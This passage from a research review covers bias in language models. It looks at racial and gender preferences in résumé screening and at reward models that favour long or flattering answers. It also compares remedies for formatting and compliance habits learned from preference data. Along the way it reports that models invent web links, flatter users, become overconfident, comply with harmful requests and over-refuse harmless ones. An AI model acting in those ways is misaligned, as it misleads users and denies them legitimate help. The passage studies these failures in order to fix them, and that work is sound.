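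| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The edit also worked when the prompt combined General Motors' description with the top-10% rule. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. But these figures are averages over four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With individual instructions, the edited models still showed gaps of up to 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender. Each instruction had about 220 pairs of decisions, so a gap of 4.5 points is a net difference of ten decisions.

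The directions transferred well to real résumés, even though they came from short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. A language model had written the 116 scenarios for an earlier study. In 2025, Nguyen and Tan erased race from two smaller models and roughly halved the bias, but they found that their edit generalised poorly from one prompt format to another.

In the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The college acts as a proxy for race, like the zip code in the loan example, so anonymising the résumé doesn't remove the signal. The edit mostly removed its effect, presumably because the model inferred race from the college and represented it along the same direction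 as explicit signs of race. Editing that direction should have little effect on how the model represents prestige and region, which a college also signals. In Gemma-3 12B the edit overcorrected, leaving a gap of 2.1 points in favour of the White candidates.

The edit reduced general knowledge only slightly, except in Gemma-3 12B. It also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of all candidates after it. Mistral accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates before, and 33% of all candidates after. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that alone should bring the overall rate between the two groups' original rates. In both models the rate ended outside that range, so the edit must have changed something besides the use of race and gender.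 An employer would need to recheck the model's acceptance rate after editing it.

### Alignment training as a source

A developer who wants to correct the data must first know which data created the preference. Large language models are pretrained on vast amounts of ordinary text, then go through alignment training, which uses curated examples and human preferences to make them helpful and inoffensive.

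Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. In the 20 models with alignment training, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women, 8% higher for Black candidates and 6% lower for disabled candidates than for otherwise identical candidates. The nine pretrained models showed the same pattern more weakly.

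Ten comparisons between a pretrained model and its aligned version isolate the effect of alignment training. The training multiplied women's advantage by 5.0, Black candidates' advantage by 5.1 and disabled candidates' disadvantage by 2.5. It also multiplied the weight of education, experience, grades and skills by 3.4 to 4.5, because the pretrained models had barely responded to qualifications. Much of the increase in the demographic effects therefore came from models learning to do the task. Relative to the weight of qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew by between 10% and 50%, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates shrank.

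To find out why disability was treated differently, Wang and colleagues examined the alignment data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Of 110,295 safety examples, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This is a correlation across three groups in one dataset, and they did not change the examples and retrain the model to test whether the imbalance caused the difference.

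Differences between generations of models also suggest that alignment training matters. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. No later model significantly favoured White candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Developers may have found a way to train the preference out. But the prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date. A gap might still appear if they also described the company's culture or set a strict selection rule, as Karvonen and Marks's prompts did.

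The preference can also be reversed. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), six small open models rated how well a job suited a candidate whose race or gender the prompt stated. Job advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. A remedy designed to counter a preference in one fixed direction could make such cases worse. Moving activations to a midpoint does not require knowing which group the model favours, although nobody appears to have tried it on these prompts.

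### Hidden estimates of competence

Other evidence suggests that some of the underlying associations predate alignment training. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured how expert a model takes a person to be. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences typical of beginners, and called the result e. The competence score of a prompt is the projection of its last activation on this direction:

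E = hᵀe / ‖e‖

Adding e to the activations of two models made their answers harder to read, as one would expect if the models were addressing an expert, and subtracting it made the answers simpler. The edits also changed how many candidates Gemma-2 2B accepted, from 50% normally to 75% with e added and 25% with e subtracted.

Fuentes and Mueller then asked three small models work-related questions from 20 occupations and added a statement of the user's gender, race or income. The competence score varied with these details even where the reading level of the answer did not. Gemma-2 2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, with no matching difference in its answers. Both the scores and the answers varied with income. Stating a relevant occupation generally reduced the differences in competence scores, though often not in Gemma-2 9B.

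The evidence is weaker for hiring. Fuentes and Mueller write that hidden signals differ between groups there too, but their detailed results show no significant difference by race or gender in hiring rates or competence scores. Their prompts resembled the simple test, in which other models had also looked fair. The finding therefore shows that a model can have a hidden association that does not appear in its answers, but not that this association caused the gaps in the realistic tests.

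Fuentes and Mueller also compared the models with earlier versions that had not undergone instruction tuning, a part of alignment training. Instruction tuning generally raised competence scores but left the groups in largely the same order. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results if pretraining creates the associations and alignment training determines how strongly they affect decisions. In that case, better alignment data could remove the gap on familiar prompts while leaving associations that might still affect decisions on unfamiliar ones.

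### Correcting the data instead

If alignment data cause the preference, developers can correct a comparatively small dataset without repeating pretraining. Adding examples about disability to correct the imbalance in Olmo-3 might create a third preference instead of neutrality, if the existing examples about race and gender produced an advantage for Black and female candidates. It would be safer to add matched pairs of candidates who differ only in group and receive the same decision. Employers cannot make this change to a model they did not train. If the model is closed, they cannot edit its activations either, so they have to rely on instructions and on tests with realistic prompts.

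No study appears to have tested both corrected training data and an activation edit on the same résumé-screening model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares activation steering with fine-tuning on the same models, but for dialect, not hiring. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with predictions about employment, income and credit from tables of personal records.

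To change the data, they added a copy of each training record with the gender reversed. To edit the model internally, they fine-tuned it on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, penalizing any difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then trained a simple classifier on each language model's representations and measured how far its error rates for men and women violated equalized odds.

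| Model, census employment task | No remedy | Data only | Internal edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.268 | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.167 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.248 | 0.190 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.287 | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.181 |

Either remedy alone did little to reduce the disparity, but together they removed between 28% and 38% of it. This may be because the new records dealt with the link between gender and employment in this dataset, while the fine-tuning dealt with associations from earlier training. On the older Adult income data, however, the combination reduced the disparity only slightly for Llama and Phi and increased it for Gemma.

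Arzaghi and colleagues also found that training against a stereotype can reverse it. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's probability of the stereotyped answer from 81% to 0% without the penalty on the difference, and to 45% with it.

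## Reward models that favour long and flattering answers

Alignment training, which appears to strengthen the preferences seen in the hiring tests, usually relies on people comparing pairs of answers. People cannot judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on a limited set of human comparisons and use its scores instead. If an unwanted feature of an answer raises the score, the language model learns to produce more of that feature.

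### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example contains a prompt x, the answer an annotator chose and the answer the annotator rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is small when chosen answers outscore rejected ones by a wide margin. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect the loss.

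A reward model can lower this loss by giving higher scores to answers with any feature that is more common in chosen answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could use only this feature would minimise its loss by scoring answers with lists ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 higher than answers without them.

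Length and flattery both gain their advantage from human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in two large datasets. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Annotators also tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. A longer answer often contains more information, so removing the whole effect of length may also remove something people value.

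Reinforcement learning then magnifies these small advantages. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty β on moving away from the starting model π₀. The ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.64 multiplies the odds of writing a list by about 600.

### Comparing reward models with people

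Bharadwaj and colleagues took four reward models trained on Skywork data and tested them on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

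The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% for lists, which people also liked. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and an answer being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with such judges may therefore introduce more flattery than the annotators would have.

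### Adding counterfactual pairs

For their data intervention, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary examples.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, percentage points |
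|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The results for flattery and lists got worse because the models had not been overrating those features relative to people. The added pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they lower its score whether or not the model overrated it. A developer should therefore measure the direction of a bias before adding pairs against it.

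Balancing the existing data by length can cause a larger loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues report that Singhal and colleagues (2024) tried this on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of compared answers to questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another dataset, RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

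### A separate length head

ODIN, a method from 2024, changes the training objective. The reward model has two outputs, or heads, on top of one shared network: a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Their sum has to predict the human choices, and an extra term separates their roles. In outline, training minimises

−ln σ(Δr_Q + Δr_L) + λ × (|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length))

where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The length head absorbs the part of the preference that length can explain, and the developer discards it before reinforcement learning.

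The quality head's correlation with length fell to near zero on held-out data, and language models trained with it outscored conventionally trained ones at equal length. Bu and colleagues (2025) had less success when they rebuilt ODIN. A judge model preferred the ODIN model's answers 28% of the time and the uncorrected model's 31% of the time, though ODIN's answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). Both ODIN and length balancing also more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens.

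CRM, a 2025 method, uses an independence penalty instead of a second head. It penalises differences between the distributions of the reward model's representations at different values of the unwanted feature, much as HSIC penalised dependence on gender in the biographies. Lamparth and colleagues note that this enforces a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for the score to ignore the feature. In tests on reviews, one version reduced the targeted bias and made the trained language model more accurate on sentiment. Another version lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, possibly because the run had failed for other reasons.

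### Correcting the finished reward model

Huang and colleagues (2025) left the reward model's weights alone. They fitted a smooth curve f to its scores as a function of length and subtracted the curve:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

This output adjustment assumes that true quality does not depend on length. It raised RewardBench scores by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models.

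Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited the activations instead. They took the difference between the average final-layer activations for verbose and concise answers, and projected that direction out of each new answer's activations before the model scored it. Nullspace projection removed gender from the biographies in a similar way.

In the hiring tests, setting a projection to zero at every layer disabled some of the models. Here the edit applies only to the last layer. If the score is a linear function of that layer's activations, setting the projection to zero instead of to a midpoint shifts every score by the same constant, so the differences between scores don't change.

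Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for length bias on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct answer in two versions, a concise one averaging 171 words and a verbose one averaging 477. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the verbose version, but several recent ones penalised it so heavily that they often preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove length bias and apparently overcorrected. The projection narrowed the accuracy gap between the two versions in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

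The same edit worked for uncertainty. Before the projection, adding a statement of doubt to the start of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards, each model favoured direct answers on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. Flattery and a preference for the writing style of particular language models were hard to remove along a single direction. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced flattery by subtracting a probe's score from the reward, but they did not measure whether the selected answers remained good. Researchers have also subtracted concept scores from rewards when training on the Dolci preference data, which is the next case.

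Lamparth and colleagues used the same five reward models to compare the fitted curve with the projection. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval (general instructions) and GSM8K (mathematics problems). The correlations are absolute values averaged over the five models.

| Measure | No correction | Fitted curve subtracted | Direction removed |
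|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score and length, all AlpacaEval prompts pooled | 0.316 | 0.037 | – |
| The same, among answers to one AlpacaEval prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| The same, among answers to one GSM8K prompt | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of selected GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The fitted curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but slightly increased the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which is what matters when a reward model chooses between them. The curve is fitted to answers pooled across prompts, so if prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores, it includes this difference in the effect of length. Subtracting the curve then penalises long answers to every prompt. On AlpacaEval, the curve made the selected answers significantly worse for two of the five reward models, and the projection did so for one.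 The comparison may favour the projection, because Fein and Lamparth helped to develop it and the fitted curve was run with a single untuned setting.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

All these tests check whether a remedy reduces the targeted bias. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a remedy may instead move the problem to another feature, and they call this reward bias substitution. It happened in a simple form in the worked example at the start, where the weight on a proxy grew after the developer dropped the unwanted feature.

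To demonstrate the effect, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from a fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a charge for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Lamparth and colleagues used groups of four, 600 training steps and three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8), with four random seeds for each strength.

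| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
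| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice score showed no problem. But on open questions, the model became less accurate, slightly more confident and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. The model's tendency to give in when a user objected showed no significant trend.

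Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty makes a model more overconfident by further discouraging hedging, which takes up tokens and which reward models already score poorly. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8, but 15 points of that 19-point increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Their explanation accounts more easily for the rise in confidence than for the loss of accuracy. They did not test whether the trained model's reward had come to depend more on confidence, or whether the model refused more questions.

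### Why a test on fixed data can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers (the audit data). They can measure its reliance on each feature by fitting the score as a weighted sum of the features. A projection then subtracts the length term, which makes the measured reliance on length exactly zero. But the language model trained on the corrected reward writes answers that differ from the audit data.

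Suppose the score is L + C, where L is an answer's length and C is its expressed confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. In the starting model's answers, L and C have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. If both are normally distributed and β = 1, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score. The developer subtracts L from the score, leaving C.

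| | Original score, L + C | Corrected score, C |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on length in the audit data | 1 | 0 |
| Reliance on confidence in the audit data | 1 | 1 |
| Shift in average length after training | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shift in average confidence after training | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1 |

The correction doubles the rise in confidence, even though the score gives confidence the same weight as before. Rewarding length had indirectly encouraged hedging, which limited the rise, and the correction removes that effect.

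Reliance on length can also reappear when training changes the answers. Suppose the corrected score contains an extra term, 0.4 × L × C, so that length raises the score of confident answers and lowers the score of hesitant ones. One more unit of length then changes the score by 0.4C. If average confidence in the audit data is 0, the measured average reliance on length is zero. If training raises average confidence to 1, the average reliance becomes 0.4.

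Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from audit data alone can always detect such failures. A version of their construction adds true quality, Q, to the example, making the original score L + C + Q. The audit data stay the same, and only the starting language model varies.

| Correlation of L with C in the starting model | Correlation of L with Q | Effect of the correction on average C | Effect on average Q | Outcome |
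|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias moves |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any benchmark that uses only the two scores, the features and the true quality of the audit answers gives the same result in all four rows. The theorem shows that such failures can occur, but not how often. It also relies on audit data that differ from the starting model's answers. If the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate the effect of training, but the estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. In practice, benchmarks are somewhat informative. When Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models of varying quality, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation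 of 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

A second theorem gives a sufficient test, in which developers train the language model once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compare the answers' true quality and every other unwanted feature. The correction succeeds if quality rises and the other features do not change. The theorem follows almost directly from the paper's definitions of the outcomes. The test is hard to run because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, using two or more starting models. They count any change in another unwanted feature as substitution, even a reduction, so the size and direction of each change matter more than the label.

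### How far the evidence goes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in reward models and preference training, and none reported the evidence the test requires. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the reviewers' re-evaluation. Twelve reported better answers but did not track the other features sufficiently, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the remedy's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None measured confidence in those answers. These gaps leave the papers' claims unproven, but they are not evidence that the remedies failed. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, which the review did not cover, have also not been tested on a trained language model.

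The direct evidence for substitution comes from one experiment with a small language model, one reward model, one set of prompts and an answer limit of 256 tokens during training. The clearest result came from the strongest penalty, λ = 8, but even there the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, answers were 16 tokens shorter than without the penalty, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to establish with four seeds. The experiment also used a fixed penalty, which is cruder than a length head or a projection, and tested neither of those.

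Two other results also suggest that correcting one unwanted feature can strengthen another. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar length penalty to three larger language models with a different reward model, and answer quality still fell late in training as the models became overly cautious and refused too much. They did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised model, so the penalty may not have caused them. In image classification, Li and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one labelled shortcut increased reliance on another. Substitution is therefore a plausible risk for any correction aimed at one feature, but we don't know how often it happens in language models. The 12 papers that reported better answers had already trained language models or used reward models to select answers, so measuring stated confidence in those answers would be a comparatively easy way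 to find out.

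## A preference dataset that teaches formatting habits: five remedies compared

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of answers. Dolci, an open dataset from the research institute Ai2, contains 259,922 such pairs. When Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on it, the model got slightly better at reasoning questions. But it also overused bold type, tables, emoji, horizontal rules and dashes, and complied with more harmful requests. They then tried to remove these habits through the data, the reward, the activations and the prompt. Their experiments test the first section's argument that it hardly matters where developers remove a dependency if concepts are statistically independent.

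The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about two million example answers. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then used the pairs. With π₀ as the model from the first stage, DPO minimises the average of

−ln σ(β × Δ), where Δ = ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

This is the reward-model loss from the previous section, where the score is now the change in the probability that the language model assigns to an answer. Training lowers the loss by making chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely than they were at the start.

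### Predicting what the model will learn

Bhalla and colleagues looked for unwanted concepts before the second stage began. They ran both answers in every pair through the first-stage model and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features fired. Their main procedure then had three steps:

1. Group the features that tend to fire together, since an autoencoder can split one concept into several. This produced 814 concepts.
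2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer the dataset prefers. This produced 512 topics.
3. For each concept and topic, calculate

D = (average of u in the topic) − (average of u in all other pairs)

where u is the share of the concept's features that fire only in the chosen answer, minus the share that fire only in the rejected one.

A positive D predicts that training will strengthen the concept on that topic. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind. The researchers also discarded any difference that changed sign between two halves of the data.

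A second procedure selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a concept, such as physics, and finds how the chosen answers in those pairs differ from the rejected ones.

To check the predictions, the researchers compared the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO. The first procedure predicted the changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The second reached 0.58, probably because its groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. The researchers used the same kind of autoencoder features to make the predictions and to measure the outcomes. Both R² figures also come from prompts in the training set, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

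The prompt-based search did find habits that ordinary tests had missed. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's article about its own research, general tests of flattery showed almost no change after DPO, but the model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

### How the five remedies work

Ideal preference training, as in the previous section, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). With the reward r as a sum of concept terms, the multiplier becomes a product:

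π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × c₁(x, y)^(1/β) × c₂(x, y)^(1/β) × …

where cᵢ measures how clearly answer y expresses concept i. To remove a concept, the developer has to cancel its factor. Suppose the starting model uses bold in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the factor for bold multiplies these odds by 8. Training raises them to 2 to 1, so bold appears in 67% of answers. Each remedy tries to keep the odds at 1 to 4.

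Example filtering deletes whole pairs in which bold text could explain the preference. Token filtering deletes only the words or symbols that a classifier links to bold text. With either method, if bold text no longer distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, the model doesn't learn the factor of 8.

Reward shaping subtracts a concept score s from the reward, which divides the factor out again. In DPO this takes the form of an offset inside the loss:

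−ln σ(β × Δ + λ × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

Each pair changes the weights in proportion to 1 − σ(…). At the start of training Δ is zero, so without an offset this factor is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer contains much more bold and the offset is 2, and rises to 0.88 when the rejected answer contains more bold and the offset is −2. The model therefore learns less from pairs where bold might explain the preference and more from pairs where the plainer answer won, much as reweighting the bird photographs emphasised birds on unusual backgrounds.

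Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour only during training. When either answer in a pair contained bold, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, including the words "Use bold formatting heavily." Suppose this instruction alone raises the odds of bold to 2 to 1. The model then already matches the dataset's preference for bold, so training should change the weights very little. Once the developer drops the instruction, the odds return to 1 to 4.

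Activation steering during training has the same purpose. The developer adds a multiple of the bold direction to the activations while the model processes the training answers, and stops when training ends. Because the steering already strengthens the concept that the developer wants to suppress, the weights should change less to fit the preference.

In practice, each remedy relies on a classifier, a direction or an instruction that may also affect other concepts.

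### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the remedies on habits whose source they knew. They planted five traits, one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a refusal to take sides. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite 87,000 of the supervised answers to show it. They also replaced 13,680 preference pairs, about 5% of the total, with pairs in which only the chosen answer showed the trait. They needed the supervised examples because it is hard to use DPO to teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows. After both stages, the goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated reasoning questions.

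The researchers then repeated the DPO stage with each remedy except example filtering, which would simply have deleted the planted pairs. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting usually reduced the traits substantially. Token filtering was less reliable on the four broad traits.

Poor recognition of the traits does not explain this, because the directions for the broad traits achieved F1 scores of 0.96 or 0.97 on held-out answers, compared with 1.00 for goblins. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) But these scores are for whole answers. Goblins appear in particular words that a filter can delete, whereas formality also lies in sentence structure, so a sentence can still be very formal after losing the word "henceforth".

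The experiment's conditions favoured the remedies. The researchers knew each trait in advance and could write an inoculation prompt that described it exactly. The goblin prompt, for example, was an instruction to use the word three to six times. The researchers also used the same language model to write the planted answers and the examples that defined the directions.

### Real formatting habits

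Dolci's own formatting habits are a harder test, because answers with one kind of formatting are likely to contain others. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one style at a time and counted all five styles in the model's answers to reasoning questions. They did not need a judge model, because a text search can find bold type or a table. They measured success on a scale where 0% is a style's rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is its rate before DPO.

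Across 14 combinations of remedy and classifier, token filtering and reward shaping worked best, often returning the styles to about their earlier rates with little loss of accuracy. Token filtering worked here because formatting marks, such as dashes or the asterisks around a bold word, can be deleted without changing the rest of the answer. A later case covers token filtering during pretraining.

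Results varied greatly with the classifier. The table gives F1 scores for identifying which tokens belong to each style, measured on synthetic answers rather than on Dolci. Unlike a linear probe, an attention probe also uses the preceding tokens.

| Classifier | Bold | Emoji | Horizontal rules | Tables | Dashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
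| Linear probe trained on contrasting pairs | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Linear probe trained on labelled tokens (not used in the remedies) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Attention probe | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every remedy aimed at one style also reduced others. The linear probes seem to have responded to heavy formatting in general, so token filtering with a probe for one style reduced all five. Reward shaping with the same probes performed poorly, perhaps partly because of the choice of probe, since the version trained on labelled tokens was more accurate for every style.

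Using sparse-autoencoder features had smaller side effects but removed less of the formatting overall. The researchers used one feature per style, so they may have missed other features for the same style, such as one for bold in mathematical documents.

These side effects may suit a developer who wants plainer answers, but they won't suit one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables. They are the opposite of the bias substitution described for length penalties, where correcting one feature strengthened another.

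### Refusals

In some Dolci pairs, the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire found that these requests were often framed as fiction. In one, the model was to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in a world without ethics. Ai2 (2026) notes that Goodfire could trace the problem to individual pairs because Ai2 publishes them, along with intermediate versions of its models.

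Bhalla and colleagues tried to restore refusals in four models. The table shows two of them: Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolci, and Tülu 3 70B, an Ai2 model trained on a different set of 337,000 pairs. The table omits inoculation prompting because it gave no consistent improvement.

| Training | Llama: harmful responses | Llama: harmless requests answered | Llama: accuracy | Tülu: harmful responses | Tülu: harmless requests answered | Tülu: accuracy |
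|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| Example filtering | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| Reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |
| Steering on chosen answers | 5.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 17.9% | 98.4% | 62.9% |
| Steering on rejected answers | – | – | – | 8.8% | 98.8% | 62.4% |

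Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful responses in all four models but also made them refuse more harmless requests than filtering did. Filtering can only remove what the data would have taught, whereas a large enough offset can push the model beyond its starting point. With Llama, deleting 5% of the pairs returned harmful responses almost exactly to their earlier rate and preserved most of DPO's improvements. Filtering therefore looks better for a developer who only wants to undo the damage, and reward shaping for one who wants a more cautious model than the original.

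The table reports the best result for each remedy, which slightly favours remedies tried with more settings. For Llama, the researchers tried 12 settings for steering, four for reward shaping and three for filtering.

Steering on chosen answers failed with Tülu, possibly because training did not respond as the researchers expected. They had steered these answers towards compliance, expecting training to compensate by strengthening refusal. Instead, the refusal direction lost some of its influence, so steering a trained model towards compliance changed its behaviour less than before. Steering on rejected answers, where the data discourage refusal, avoided much of this problem.

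Reward shaping can reduce accuracy when its weight is high. In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues used it to make Llama more playful. As they raised the weight on playfulness from 1 to 32, the loss of accuracy relative to ordinary DPO grew from 0.3 to 10.7 points. When they instead encouraged a poetic tone on about 6,400 creative-writing pairs and left the other pairs alone, accuracy stayed within one point at every weight up to 64.

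### Habits that survived the remedies

The remedies were much less effective against the narrow habits that the prompt-based search had found. One was a genre of fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills nearby fish. Another was inventing web links when users asked for resources on sensitive subjects. A judge model assigned the fan-fiction and praise scores in the table on a scale from 1 to 7.

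| Habit | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
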